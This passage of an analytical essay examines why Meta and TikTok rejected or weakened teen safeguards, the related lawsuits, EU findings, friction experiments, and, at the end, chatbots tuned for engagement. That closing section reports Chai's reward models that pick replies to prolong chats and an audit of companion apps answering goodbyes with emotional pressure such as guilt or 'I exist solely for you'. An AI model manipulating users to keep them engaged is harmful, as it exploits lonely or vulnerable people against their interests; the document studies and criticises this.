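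Meta replies that it has added protections all along. Michigan Public (2026) reports that Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram since 2018, testified at the states' trial that there are "no silver bullets" and that the company has to do many things that add up. That is a reasonable general approach to child safety, but it doesn't explain why Meta left out this measure in 2020, when five of its teams wanted it.

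### Hidden like counts

The number of likes under a photograph shows users how popular they and others are. Meta's researchers had linked high counts to negative social comparison, in which people feel worse after comparing themselves with others. In 2019 Mosseri announced that Instagram would test hiding the counts, a test known inside the company as Project Daisy.

Hiding the counts reduced how often both teenagers and adults compared likes, by a statistically significant amount. Researchers also concluded that hiding them would make users "significantly less likely to feel worse about themselves". However, the brief doesn't give the size of either effect, and comparing likes less often is a much narrower outcome than better mental health. An internal document does quantify the effects on the business, at minus 1% for advertising revenue and minus 0.29% for time spent.

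The loss of time was tiny. A later Instagram planning document, described by the local broadcaster KQ2, projected average use of 40 minutes in 2023, and 0.29% of that is about seven seconds. The lost revenue was probably harder to accept, because the company earns substantially all its money from advertising.

Meta shelved the default after tests in early 2020. An employee called the change "pretty negative to FB metrics", and the lawyers, not the employee, give this as the reason for the decision. Their explanation is plausible, but it was not the only reason, because executives also doubted the benefit. Zuckerberg saw "something nice" in not counting likes but remained unconvinced that a full launch would be positive. According to another internal document, Instagram would need stronger evidence of Daisy's importance than it had presented to him in February.

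Members of the safety teams complained that the bar for wellbeing improvements was "too high to be achievable". One doubted that Meta could ever ship a broad wellbeing change if it couldn't ship this one, given the research and publicity behind it. They had a point about the burden of proof, because a loss of revenue or time spent is much easier to measure than a gain in wellbeing.

In 2021 Instagram released hidden like counts as a setting that users had to switch on. Early figures showed that 0.72% of users did so. Among young users, the share was 3.48% between January 2023 and March 2025. Jayakumar testified that the opt-in version did not address the core problem of negative social comparison.

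Few teenagers used Instagram's other optional tools either. A reminder called Take a Break had an adoption rate of 0.45%, and 0.08% of young users switched on a tool that limits comments and messages from strangers. The Jerusalem Post reports that Francesco Fogu, Instagram's director of product design, said at the states' trial that the company had known fewer people would use Take a Break if it was not the default. Meta had nevertheless announced that more than 90% of teenagers who set the reminders kept them on. That may well be accurate, but it covers only the few who had turned them on. SBS reports that Mosseri admitted in court that he had promoted new safety tools for teenagers without disclosing how few people used them in early testing.

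### Filters that imitate cosmetic surgery

The third proposal was to ban Instagram filters that reshape a user's face in photos or videos in ways that would otherwise take plastic surgery. Meta knew that teenage girls were among the heaviest users of these filters. It had already banned the filters temporarily in October 2019 while it consulted 18 outside experts.

Meta wrote that a large majority of the experts recommended prohibiting the filters, citing known effects on body image and mental health. At the Los Angeles trial in 2026, the plaintiff's lawyer, Mark Lanier, told the court that all 18 experts had raised concerns, according to Education Week (2026). Both statements can be true, because an expert can have concerns about a filter without wanting to ban it.

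Zuckerberg lifted the ban in May 2020. Users could again create and share the filters, but Instagram would not recommend them or list them in its gallery of effects. An internal document listed "competitiveness/growth" among the key considerations for the decision, on the grounds that "any restriction is likely to reduce engagement if people go elsewhere".

Several executives objected. One wrote to Zuckerberg as the parent of two teenage girls. One of the girls had been in hospital twice, partly because of body dysmorphia, a disorder in which people become preoccupied with imagined or minor flaws in their appearance. The executive accepted the decision but said, for the record, that it was wrong "given the risks".

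Zuckerberg has given other reasons under oath. In a deposition described by Fortune (2026), he cited people's freedom to express themselves and constant pressure to "censor our services". He also said that none of the anecdotes people gave him amounted to "clear evidence that this was going to be harmful". According to Quartz, he told the Los Angeles jury that the decisions were complicated and that it was unsurprising people disagreed about them.

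The argument about expression has some force, because a ban applies to adults who use the filters as a joke as well as to teenagers who are unhappy with their faces. The argument about evidence is weaker, because Meta had more than anecdotes. A literature review by its staff had linked edited selfies to body dissatisfaction and eating disorders, and a survey of 100,000 people had found that sharing or viewing filtered selfies made people feel worse. Much of this kind of research can't establish that filters cause the harm, so Zuckerberg could fairly call it inconclusive. But the evidence for lost engagement was no stronger. The document that lists growth as a consideration makes a general claim about "any restriction", and the lawyers quote no test of this one's effect. Meta accepted that general claim as a reason to lift the ban, even though Zuckerberg wanted clear proof of harm before keeping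 it.

### Project Mercury

While executives were arguing about evidence, Meta was preparing Project Mercury, an experiment that could have provided relevant data. Its researchers designed the sthudy in late 2019 with the survey company Nielsen. They planned to ask a randomly chosen group to stop using Facebook and Instagram for a month and to compare them with people who carried on as normal. They would measure wellbeing, political polarisation, news consumption and daily social contact, using surveys, Facebook and Instagram records, and data from participants' phones. The researchers considered the design much better than those of outside studies.

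In pilot tests, people who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison. Meta then ended the project. Employees wrote that the "existing media narrative around the company" had biased the participants' answers. Like the plaintiffs, Insurance Journal's *Meta Buried ‘Causal’ Evidence of Social Media Harm, Court Filings Allege* (2025), a Reuters report, describes Meta as shutting down research after it found causal evidence of harm. According to HackerNoon's summary, Meta replied that it stopped the study because the method was flawed.

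The flaw is real because everyone in Project Mercury would have known whether they had given up Facebook, whereas participants in a drug trial don't know whether they are taking the drug or a placebo. Somebody who has read for years that Facebook is bad for them may expect to feel better without it and answer the survey accordingly. Random assignment doesn't remove this bias, because only one group gave up Facebook.

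The flaw was foreseeable, however, and researchers can investigate it. They could ask participants what they expect before assigning them to groups, then see whether those who didn't expect to improve also do. They could also measure outcomes that depend less on opinion, such as whether people slept longer, which the phone data might have helped show. Nick Clegg asked colleagues whether it was "really possible to claim" that media coverage explained the whole effect. Another employee wrote that the study did show a causal impact on social comparison. The study stopped after the pilots, so Clegg's question was left unanswered.

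However, the plaintiffs claim more than the Mercury pilots can support. The brief gives no sample size or effect size. The results it quotes concern a week without Facebook, not Instagram, and don't single out teenagers, so they provide little evidence about whether private accounts or hidden likes would have helped a 14-year-old. The plaintiffs also accuse Meta of lying when it told the Senate in December 2020 that it could not determine whether greater use among teenage girls went with more depression. The pilots alone don't prove that Meta lied, although the lawyers also rely on surveys of teenagers. None of the documents they quote gives engagement as the reason for ending the study, so that motive is inferred from Meta's interest in the result.

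One employee worried that if Meta withheld bad results and they leaked, people would compare it to tobacco companies that had concealed what they knew about cigarettes, a comparison the plaintiffs now make.

### The Los Angeles verdict and the settlement with the states

The first of these disputes to reach a jury was a bellwether trial, a test case that helps both sides judge what many similar claims are worth. Fortune (2026) reports that the plaintiff, a young woman identified as Kaley G.M., opened an Instagram account at age nine and said beauty filters had contributed to her body dysmorphia. TikTok and Snapchat settled before the trial, leaving Meta and Google, which owns YouTube, as defendants.

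On 25 March 2026 the jury found that Meta and Google had negligently designed their services in ways that fostered addictive use and substantially contributed to the plaintiff's mental health diagnoses. Daily Journal's *Landmark verdict targets social media design, awards $6 million* (2026) reports that the jury awarded $3 million in compensation, of which Meta must pay 70% and Google 30%. The jury added $3 million in punitive damages the same afternoon, according to MediaPost's *Jury Sides Against Meta, Google In Media Addiction Trial*. A day earlier, a New Mexico jury had ordered Meta to pay $375 million in a separate case about child safety.

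Meta responded that teenage mental health is "profoundly complex and cannot be linked to a single app", while Google said that YouTube is a streaming platform, not a social media site. Michigan Public's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (2026) also quotes a juror who said, "We wanted them to feel it." Both companies filed notices of appeal in July 2026 (Fortune, 2026). The verdict concerned one young woman's injuries and the design of two services, and it did not settle why Meta had rejected any particular safeguard in 2020.

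The states' case went to trial in August 2026, but Meta settled it after little more than a week. Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms* reports that the judge approved the $17.1 billion agreement the same day. The settlement contains no finding about who was right. JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026) reports that Meta must now hide like counts from teenagers by default and restrict some appearance-altering filters, and that most of its obligations last ten years. California's attorney general described the provision on likes as a ban on displaying the counts on minors' posts, according to Michigan Public (2026). The two descriptions differ in whether a teenager can turn the counts back on.

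The settlement's filter restrictions were a smaller change. Expert Institute, which provides expert witnesses to lawyers, reports that Meta was already blocking cosmetic-surgery filters for teenagers and that the settlement added a block on extreme make-up filters.

### Why Meta's answer changed

New evidence explains little of this. Researchers had recommended private accounts in 2019, and the tests of hidden like counts were finished by the time Meta shelved that default in 2020. If the evidence was too weak then, the plaintiffs' documents don't show a later study that made it strong enough. An internal survey in July 2021 found that 13% of users aged 13 to 15 had received unwanted sexual advances on Instagram in the previous week. That might have strengthened the case for private accounts, but Meta took three more years to extend default privacy to everyone under 18.

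A smaller loss to Meta explains the changes of 2021 much better. Meta applied the private default only to new users under 16, which avoided cutting off connections that existing teenagers had already made. It also kept nearly all the revenue by making hidden likes optional, since hardly anyone used the setting. In both cases Meta could announce a protection that few of its existing teenage users had. The narrower private default still had some value, because it would cover a growing share of teenagers as new users joined each year.

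Publicity and pressure from regulators probably mattered too, although the evidence is weaker. Members of the growth team dismissed private accounts as a public relations exercise, and the employee who complained about regulators gave a similar explanation for the 2021 launch. But all of them disliked the policy and were guessing at their colleagues' motives. The leak of Haugen's documents that autumn can't explain the launch, which Meta had decided on months earlier. For Teen Accounts, the only evidence is that Meta announced them in September 2024, when the lawsuits were well under way. Meta attributes them to parents' concerns. The school districts' lawyers concede that the deadline for obtaining documents kept them from investigating Meta's internal views of the new accounts.

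The law had its clearest effect on like counts. Meta had the technology to hide them in 2019 and offered an optional setting in 2021, but agreed to hide them by default only in the middle of a trial. The judge had limited the states' harmful-design claims to appearance-altering features, tools for restricting time and Instagram's support for multiple accounts. Like counts were not included, so the states obtained by agreement a safeguard that they could not have pursued as a harmful-design claim.

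The settlement also addresses a concern that Meta's staff had raised about the filters, that users would "go elsewhere". Tech Policy Press reports that some of the stricter terms, including a longer block on night-time use and a tighter daily limit, will apply only if Meta's rivals become subject to similar rules. If that happens, Meta will also owe the states more money. Fortune (2026) regards the whole agreement as cheap for Meta and as a way to constrain TikTok and YouTube. Even so, a company loses fewer users by adopting a safeguard when its competitors have to adopt it too, and the growth team's 2020 forecasts would have been different if TikTok had faced the same requirement.

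## Time limits, prompts and pauses: TikTok's documents and published experiments

TikTok has had a 60-minute daily limit for teenagers since 2023. Time limits are harder to reconcile with engagement metrics than private accounts or hidden likes, which may reduce use as a side effect. A time limit is meant to reduce use, so it has failed if use doesn't fall.

### TikTok's 60-minute prompt

By default, TikTok users under 18 have to enter a passcode to keep watching after 60 minutes in a day, according to The Daily Star's *Leaked TikTok Court Docs Reveal Time Limit Tool Failed*. Parents can also set limits of between 40 minutes and two hours. A teenager who knows the passcode can continue, so in practice the default limit is a prompt that adds a few seconds' delay and a moment to think.

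Most of what outsiders know about the prompt's effect comes from a lawsuit that Kentucky's attorney general filed against TikTok in October 2024. The public version of the complaint accidentally included passages that were meant to stay secret. The main result, quoted by WKYU (2024), a Kentucky public radio station, is that teenagers' average use in an experiment fell from 108.5 minutes a day to about 107, or by 1.4%. Several news organisations report these figures, but the complaint is the only source.

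The complaint also describes how TikTok judged the tool. ABC News' *TikTok was aware of risks kids and teens face on its platform*, an Associated Press report, says TikTok had three measures of success, none of which was a fall in teenagers' screen time. The first was "improving public trust in the TikTok platform via media coverage". OPB's *Shocking revelations about teens in redacted TikTok documents* (2024) attributes the phrase to a TikTok project manager and presents it as the tool's "real goal", which is the reporters' interpretation. TikTok may have wanted the tool to work as well as bring good publicity, but under these measures it could count as a success even if screen time stayed the same. Kentucky says that TikTok did not revisit the design after seeing the result.

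TikTok replied that the complaint cherry-picked quotations and took outdated documents out of context, and pointed out that it had introduced its safeguards voluntarily, according to KSL's *TikTok was aware of risks kids and teens face on its platform*. The complaint was written by an accuser, and a fuller record might explain why TikTok left the prompt as it was. But TikTok did not give a different result for the experiment in this reply.

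### How much lost time TikTok would accept

TikTok also capped how much the tool could reduce use. *Measuring Risk* (Chapman and Steinberg, 2026) compares the risk reports that TikTok and Meta file in Europe with documents from American lawsuits, drawing largely on experts hired by the plaintiffs. It quotes TikTok's head of research and development as saying that the company could "accept a 5% drop in stay time" from screen-time tools for groups such as minors and excessive users. Chapman and Steinberg write that TikTok "initially" required this cap, so it may have relaxed the rule later. A senior product manager said that the tools must not have a "negative impact to guardrail metrics", which also included retention. According to the Associated Press report, TikTok planned to "revisit the design" if the time limit reduced teenagers' use by more than 10%.

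Neither threshold leaves room for a limit that teenagers obey. If every teenager had stopped at 60 minutes, the average could not have been above 60, and use would have fallen by at least

$$\frac{108.5 - 60}{108.5} \approx 45\%.$$

A 5% tolerance allows a fall of 5.4 minutes, about a ninth of that. For most safeguards, a guardrail metric measures a side effect. Here the fall in minutes is both the guardrail metric and the natural measure of success, and TikTok wanted that fall to stay small.

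However, TikTok could have made this version of the prompt several times as effective without breaching the guardrail. The fall of 1.5 minutes was little more than a quarter of the 5% tolerance, and Kentucky said in its complaint that the decrease was far less than TikTok "expected and had approved as acceptable". Lost use therefore explains why TikTok would have refused a strict limit, but not why it settled for one this weak. The measures of success explain that better, since a prompt can get favourable coverage on the day it is announced, regardless of its later effect on use.

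Chapman and Steinberg calculate what the 5% rule meant for heavy users. An internal table shows that a tenth of users aged 13 to 17 spent more than four hours a day on TikTok, so a 5% cut would save them about 12 minutes a day. That figure is correct as an average, but the rule didn't limit how much time any one person could save. If one heavy user in ten halved their time and the rest changed nothing, the group's average would also fall by 5%. A tool could therefore pass the rule while greatly helping a minority, provided it did nothing for everyone else.

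One of the plaintiffs' experts reports a different test result, a fall of about 10 minutes on weekdays and 15 at weekends, which is hard to reconcile with the 1.5-minute figure. It would be a drop of 9% to 14% from an average of 108.5 minutes, well over the 5% limit. It would be only 4% to 6% of four hours a day, so the expert may be describing heavier users or a different set of tools. Even a 15-minute fall is far less than a real limit on use would save.

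Chapman and Steinberg regard revenue as TikTok's motive for protecting time spent. They quote an employee's comment on the planned tests: "since these users are ads-touching users, it could also lead to revenue loss". The employee was asking for coordination with the advertising teams. The comment shows that staff considered revenue, but not that revenue determined the 5% figure.

### Defaults are not enough

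Hardly any teenagers switched on Instagram's optional protections, and TikTok's optional tools had similarly few users. TikTok's figures also show that a default can reach most users and still achieve little. Between January 2024 and January 2025, 77 to 91% of users had the daily limit reminder, which was on by default, while about 1.5% had screen-time breaks and 0.7 to 1.8% had sleep reminders. TikTok's own surveys had found that 20 to 59% of users wanted more help managing their time, but only 37% knew the tools existed. One of the plaintiffs' experts counted seven steps to change the settings.

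A tool's average effect depends on how many people have it, how many of them stop when it appears, and how much time they save by stopping. Suppose that 80% of teenagers get the 60-minute prompt and that each would otherwise watch for 108.5 minutes. A 1.5-minute fall in average use would then mean that about 4% of those who see the prompt stop for the day. Real use varies much more, so this is only a rough estimate, but it suggests that the prompt had little effect because teenagers could easily keep watching, not because too few of them saw it.

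The same was true of TikTok's Take a Break videos, introduced in 2022 to interrupt long sessions. Internal researchers blamed the videos' "very low friction", which let people skip past them. An undated study found that 91% of users watched less than five seconds of the videos. TikTok's staff also doubted that teenagers could make good use of voluntary tools. One document states that "minors do not have executive function" to control their screen time.

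TikTok had removed pauses elsewhere in the product. Massachusetts, which is also suing TikTok, cites internal research from November 2020 in which users partly blamed the continuous scroll and the lack of breaks between videos for their trouble managing time. It also says internal tests found that autoplay, which starts the next video without a tap, increased sharing and viewing time. A company that judges every change by time spent will keep removing small pauses because each removal looks like an improvement, and a single prompt at 60 minutes then has to counteract the effect of all the removals.

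TikTok had a business case for better tools. According to one of the plaintiffs' experts, half of the former users in an internal survey cited time management as an issue. If people leave TikTok because they can't control their use, a tool that helps them control it could stop some from leaving or bring some back. The Massachusetts complaint seems to cite the same survey but describes the respondents as TikTok users, not former users. If that description is right, the survey is much weaker evidence of why people leave.

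### The European Commission's findings

The European Union has made the strongest official criticism of these tools. Its Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to assess the risks their services pose, including risks to minors' wellbeing, and to take effective measures against them. On 6 February 2026 the European Commission, which enforces the law, announced a preliminary finding that TikTok's design was addictive and broke those rules. In *Addictive design on online platforms*, a briefing from the European Parliament's research service, Negreiro and Anaç (2026) describe this as the first enforcement action to target a platform's harmful design rather than matters such as illegal content or competition.

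The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026) says that the time tools don't seem to help users control their use, because they are "easy to dismiss and introduce limited friction". Parental controls may fail because parents need time and skill to set them up. The Commission thinks TikTok has to change the service's basic design, for example by switching off infinite scroll after a while, introducing effective breaks, including at night, and adapting the system that recommends videos. It based these views partly on TikTok's internal data, so it had better evidence than most outside critics, but the press release gives no figures for the tools' effect.

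TikTok called the findings "categorically false" (Desmarais, 2026, *TikTok's addictive design breaches EU law, Commission says*). According to the Irish broadcaster RTÉ, TikTok argues that there is no scientific consensus on the effects of screen time, so it concentrates on letting users choose for themselves. It quotes a 2025 UNICEF study that found no clear evidence that screen time directly harms children's mental health. TikTok has also added badges for people who keep to a limit they set or stay off the app at night.

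The point about evidence is fair against any claim that an hour is safe and two hours are harmful, but it is a weaker defence of these particular tools. The UNICEF study concerns screen time in general, while the Commission criticised TikTok for disregarding how much minors use the app at night and how often they open it. Chapman and Steinberg report that TikTok's own studies found 19% of users aged 13 to 15 and 25% of those aged 16 to 17 were active between midnight and five in the morning. A policy of letting users choose is also hard to reconcile with the statement in internal documents that minors can't regulate their own use. Even for adults, a tool supports choice only if it helps them do what they had decided to do.

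The findings are still preliminary. TikTok has the right to reply, and a final decision against it could bring a fine of up to 6% of annual turnover, according to IT-Online. In May, Negreiro and Anaç described the investigation as ongoing. Further preliminary findings followed, on the protection of minors in July and again in November. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* concerns repeated recommendations of similar videos about subjects such as sadness or body image, not the time tools.

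Isola (2026), in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, criticises TikTok's risk report for measuring its user tools "by adoption, not effect", a criticism that applies to both cases. For instance, TikTok reports that about 2.6 million people in the EU had filtered out particular words or hashtags, but not whether they then saw less of what upset them. Judged by adoption, the 60-minute prompt would count as a great success, with a rate of up to 91%.

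Kentucky's case is also unfinished. The Scott Circuit Court (2026) refused to dismiss it in February 2026, and the claims that TikTok misled parents about its screen-time tools can proceed, according to State AG Report's *TikTok Can’t Scroll Past Kentucky’s Lawsuit*. At this stage a court decides only whether the allegations would break the law if they were true, so Kentucky still has to prove them.

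### Prompts that cost little and still worked

A prompt can be useful even if people can dismiss it, according to the best published experiment on such a prompt. In *Reconsidering Tweets*, Katsaros, Yang and Fratamico (2021) tested a message that appeared on Twitter when someone was about to post an offensive reply. It displayed the draft and asked whether the person wanted to review it. The person could edit the reply, delete it or post it unchanged with one tap.

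Twitter used an algorithm to choose which replies would trigger the prompt. Before the experiment, outside reviewers judged a sample of the replies it had flagged, and a majority of reviewers rated 95% of them toxic. Over six weeks in early 2021, Twitter enrolled 219,052 users, each when they first wrote a qualifying reply. Half saw the prompt up to twice a day, and the rest were a control group who never saw it.

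People in the prompted group sent an average of 5.80 offensive replies, 6.4% fewer than the control group's 6.20. They sent 1.3% more replies in total, a difference that chance could easily explain, and the margin of error rules out a loss of more than about 1.1%. If a company had used total replies as a guardrail metric and allowed a loss of up to 2%, the prompt would have passed.

After seeing the prompt, people sent 69% of their replies unchanged, cancelled 9% and edited 22%. The researchers examined 100 edited replies and found that only 37 had become less offensive. Many others had asterisks in place of letters, and three were worse than before. Altogether, the prompt prevented or softened about one in six of the interrupted replies.

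However, the prompt also affected later replies. In the prompted group, 4% fewer people wrote a second offensive reply and 13% fewer wrote a fifth. People outside the experiment also responded slightly less offensively, with 2.9% of their replies crossing the threshold instead of 3.1%. But users became more likely to send their drafts unchanged as they saw the prompt more often, so Katsaros and colleagues suggest changing its wording or design from time to time.

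All three researchers worked for Twitter, which also paid for the study, and a company is more likely to publish an experiment that went well. The paper also reports replies rather than return visits, so its results would only indirectly reflect users who found the prompt patronising and opened Twitter less often.

Two smaller tests by companies had similar results. In 2020 Twitter began asking people who were about to share an article they hadn't opened whether they would like to read it first. The company said that people opened articles 40% more often after seeing the prompt, and that the number who opened an article before sharing it rose by 33%. These figures don't show how many people read the articles they opened. In 2021 TikTok tested a label on videos whose claims fact-checkers could not confirm, with a second warning for anyone who tried to share one. Sharing of these videos fell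 by 24% and likes by 7%.

The TikTok label would have lowered a metric such as Facebook's "meaningful social interactions", because that metric counted shares and likes, but it might well have left a retention metric unchanged. Whether a prompt appears to reduce engagement therefore depends on which metric the company chooses, even when users behave in exactly the same way.

These prompts and the 60-minute limit are equally easy to dismiss, so ease of dismissal can't explain the difference between them. Timing probably explains some of it. Twitter's prompt interrupted only about 1% of a person's replies, just as they were about to send something they might regret. It also gave an angry user the option to rewrite the reply and stay in the conversation. TikTok's limit interrupts people when their time runs out, perhaps in the middle of a video they are enjoying, and the alternative it offers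 is to leave. Twitter's prompt can therefore help people without reducing their use, while a time limit can help only through the lost use itself or what people do with the time instead.

### Pauses and limits that people choose

Friction can also reduce use substantially when people have asked for it. The app one sec makes its users wait a few seconds before another app opens, then asks whether they still want to open it. *Directing smartphone use through the self-nudge app one sec* (Grüning, Riedel and Lorenz-Spreen, 2023) followed 280 of its users for six weeks. In 36% of cases, they decided not to open the app they had tapped. By the sixth week, they also tried to open these apps 37% less often than in the first.

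These numbers are far larger than TikTok's, but they come from people who wanted to cut down enough to install an app. This part of the study had no control group, and some users might have cut down anyway. The researchers therefore ran a separate experiment with 500 people to find out which part of the pause was effective. Offering a clear way to turn back had the strongest effect, the delay helped too, and a message that encouraged people to think about their use did not. A typical break reminder is almost the reverse, with a message and an easy way to continue.

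*Digital Addiction* (2022), by the economists Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song, separates two reasons why people use these apps more than they intend to. Temptation means that people use an app more in the moment than they had planned. Habit means that using it today makes them want it more tomorrow. The two can occur together. A limit set in advance helps with temptation, and a period of lower use weakens a habit.

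The economists recruited about 2,000 American adults with Android phones and randomly offered them two kinds of help. One was money for using social media and a few other apps less for three weeks. The other was a tool for setting daily limits on each app. Changes to a limit took effect the next day, so users couldn't give themselves more time on impulse.

- The payment reduced use by 56 minutes a day while it lasted. In the three weeks after it ended, use was still 19 minutes a day lower than in the control group, and in the next three weeks it was 12 minutes lower. Since nobody was being paid any more, the remaining difference is evidence of habit.
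- The limits reduced use by 22 minutes a day, or about 16%, over 12 weeks. Nobody had to use them. If people had been using their phones exactly as much as they wanted, they would have had no reason to bind themselves, so this is evidence of temptation.

The economists estimated from these results that self-control problems cause 31% of social media use. The estimate depends on their model of how people choose, and the volunteers may have been unusually interested in their screen time. The effect of the limits is more direct evidence, and it is about 15 times as large as the one in TikTok's test.

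The comparison is imperfect because TikTok set the same limit for every teenager, while the adults in the experiment chose their own. The experiment still weakens the claim that people don't want to use these apps less. TikTok could also adopt the experiment's version of user choice, in which people decide in advance and the app makes it slightly inconvenient to change their minds.

Such a tool need not reduce total use by much. If 1.5% of users switched on a limit that halved their time on the app, and they were otherwise typical, total use would fall by only 0.75%. That is well within TikTok's 5% tolerance for screen-time tools, unless the company measured the loss only among the people who used them. Fear of losing engagement can explain why a company avoids strict defaults, but it is a poor reason to weaken an optional tool.

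### Effects that appear after the test

All these effects can change over time, and not always in the same direction. Facebook tested sending people far fewer notifications, keeping only those they were most likely to care about. Meta's data scientists later explained that visits fell at first, but the loss disappeared over about a year, and people who received fewer notifications ended up using Facebook more. One likely reason is that people stop paying attention to notifications when most are trivial, and they need time to learn that the remaining ones are worth opening.

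Based on a two-week launch test, the company would have rejected this change. That would have been a mistake even by its own standards, because the change was good for engagement in the long run.

Google had studied the same kind of learning in search advertising. Extra advertisements earn money at once, but people who see many poor ones learn to ignore them. Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015), in *Focusing on the Long-term*, worked out how to measure this. They showed two groups of users different numbers of advertisements for a long period, and then showed both groups the same ones. Any remaining difference in clicking must have come from what people had learned in the first period. Google used this work when it halved the advertising in mobile search results, because the researchers expected users' response to make up for the lost revenue.

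*Digital Addiction* uses payments to run the same kind of test. In both studies, the researchers treat one group differently, stop, and then measure the effects that remain. With notifications and advertisements, people gradually came to trust the product more, so a short test exaggerated the company's loss from restraint. Habit has the opposite effect. People who use an app less for a while come to want it less, so a short test understates the company's loss, and perhaps the user's benefit too.

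This limits the argument that protecting users "pays in the long run". The argument should hold for changes that remove an annoyance, but not for a time limit that works by weakening a habit, because the lost use is then likely to persist. A company that ships safeguards only when engagement eventually recovers will accept the first kind of change and reject the second, however long it waits.

A company could use Google's method to test whether a nightly reminder changes users' habits or works only while it is on. It could give some users the reminder for three months, switch it off, and then see whether they kept going to bed earlier than users who never had it. TikTok could run such a test easily. It has restricted notifications to teenagers at night since 2023, from 9pm for those aged 13 to 15 and from 10pm for those aged 16 and 17, and Chapman and Steinberg found that it tracks how such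 restrictions affect "business metrics". The results have not appeared in the lawsuits or in TikTok's risk reports.

### How a retention test favours weak safeguards

A safeguard can pass a retention test because it protects people without driving them away, as Twitter's prompt seems to have done, or because people ignore it. The test doesn't distinguish between these cases, and weak safeguards are easy to design.

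Suppose that a company's teams propose 100 safeguards over several years. Eighty do very little, and the company ships them all. The other 20 protect people, but the company rejects half of them because they reduce use by more than it will tolerate. The share of safeguards that work therefore falls from one in five of those proposed to one in nine of the 90 shipped. This can happen without anyone intending or noticing it. Each decision looks reasonable, and the company can truthfully present a long list of safety features.

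The numbers are invented, and real proposals may be better or worse. Facebook's weaker "bad for the world" demotion is a good fit, since the team kept adjusting the design until sessions stopped falling. TikTok's limit fits only partly. Its guardrail would have excluded a strict version, but the company shipped one much weaker than the guardrail allowed. Selecting safeguards by retention limits how strong they can be, but a company that asks for no evidence of benefit has no reason to make them even that strong.

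Twitter's experiment is the main evidence that the problem is avoidable. It measured the harm by counting offensive replies, which were common enough to count within six weeks. The researchers could show that the harm fell while ordinary conversation carried on, so the small effect on engagement was good news rather than ambiguous. Without that measure, they would have known only that total replies had not changed, and a useless prompt would have produced the same result.

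Many wellbeing safeguards could have a measure like this, even when the harm that matters most is rare. For a break reminder such as ChatGPT's, the company could count how many people stop within a few minutes of seeing it, how long they stay away, and whether these numbers differ at three in the morning. It could then require a minimum effect on these measures as well as setting a maximum loss of engagement. The measures are still proxies, since someone who stops chatting may open another app. But these behaviors are common enough to measure in an ordinary test, and with such a requirement TikTok could have seen the weakness of its break videos at once, because it knew that 91% of people watched them for less than five seconds.

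## Experiments on whether returning to a chatbot means it is good for the user

Some chatbot companies have trained their products directly on signs that users will keep talking. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes how Chai Research did this for its app, where people chat with bots that play friends, mentors or fictional characters. Irvine and colleagues treat a captivating chatbot as a good one, and assume that people who enjoy the replies will talk for longer and come back more often.

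### Training a chatbot on signs of engagement

The method has three steps:

1. Chai collected 50 million records of a bot's reply and what the user did next. Software labelled each reply automatically. In one version, a reply counted as engaging if the user sent at least a set number of further messages, usually one or two. In another, it counted as engaging unless the user pressed the button that asks for a different reply.
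2. Chai trained a second, much smaller model to predict the label from the recent conversation. This is called a reward model.
3. In live use, the chatbot drafted several replies to each message, the reward model scored them, and the user saw only the one with the highest score.

In symbols, if $R(r)$ is the score of a draft $r$ and the chatbot writes $N$ drafts, the user receives

$$r^{*} = \underset{r \in \{r^1,\dots,r^N\}}{\operatorname{argmax}}\; R(r).$$

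Chai mostly used four drafts. Using sixteen made conversations even longer, but took more computing power and risked slower replies. Each second of added delay shortened conversations by about 3%.

The company then compared three reward models with the plain chatbot over 30 days, giving each version to a separate group of new users.

| What the reward model predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in share of users active on day 30 |
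| --- | --- | --- |
| The user will continue | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user won't ask for another reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

These are relative changes, so a 30% rise could mean going from 10% of users to 13%. The paper is also rough in places (one result reads "+13.62 ± X%"). Each retention figure has a margin of error of about 4.5 points, so the order of the first two rows is probably right but not certain.

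Even so, the table shows that different engagement metrics can favor different models, since the model that lengthened conversations the most did the least for retention. Asking for a different reply is a small complaint, and a chatbot that drew fewer of these complaints brought more people back without making them talk much longer. That fits Bing's reasoning that satisfied users return. The retention gains also kept growing over the month, so a one-week test would have understated them.

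But Chai did not ask users how they were, so a reply that keeps a lonely user up until four in the morning gets the same label as a good joke. Under the first kind of label, when a user says goodnight and the bot says goodnight back, the bot's reply usually counts as a failure because the conversation stops, while a reply that gets the user to answer once more counts as a success.

### Replies that make it harder to leave

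Some companion apps respond to a goodbye with emotional pressure to stay. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) tested six popular apps 200 times each. In each test, they had OpenAI's GPT-4o play the user for four exchanges, sent a scripted goodbye, and judged whether the app's reply used such pressure. On five of the apps, 37% of replies did, ranging from 13.5% on Chai to 59% on PolyBuzz. None of the replies from the sixth, a wellness app called Flourish, did.

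The audit shows what the apps do when users say goodbye, but not whether anyone designed them to do it, so it doesn't establish the authors' conclusion that some companies actively exploit goodbyes. A bot playing a jealous lover may plead because jealous lovers in fiction plead. Chai's low figure also suggests that training a chatbot to keep conversations going doesn't always produce clingy goodbyes, although the company may have changed its training method by 2025.

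To test how such replies affect people, the researchers asked 1,161 adults to talk to a chatbot called Jessie for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. Jessie gave one of six randomly chosen replies, and people could then leave or carry on for up to ten minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read one of the exchanges, imagined it came from an app they used, and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app.

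| Reply to the goodbye | Seconds stayed | Further messages | Intention to stop using the app (0 to 100) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neutral | 16 | 0.2 | 46 |
| Surprise that the user is leaving already | 43 | 1.0 | 48 |
| "I exist solely for you, remember?" | 42 | 0.9 | 70 |
| Complaint about an unanswered question | 55 | 1.5 | 60 |
| Grabbing the user's arm | 63 | 1.6 | 74 |
| "before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 98 | 3.6 | 43 |

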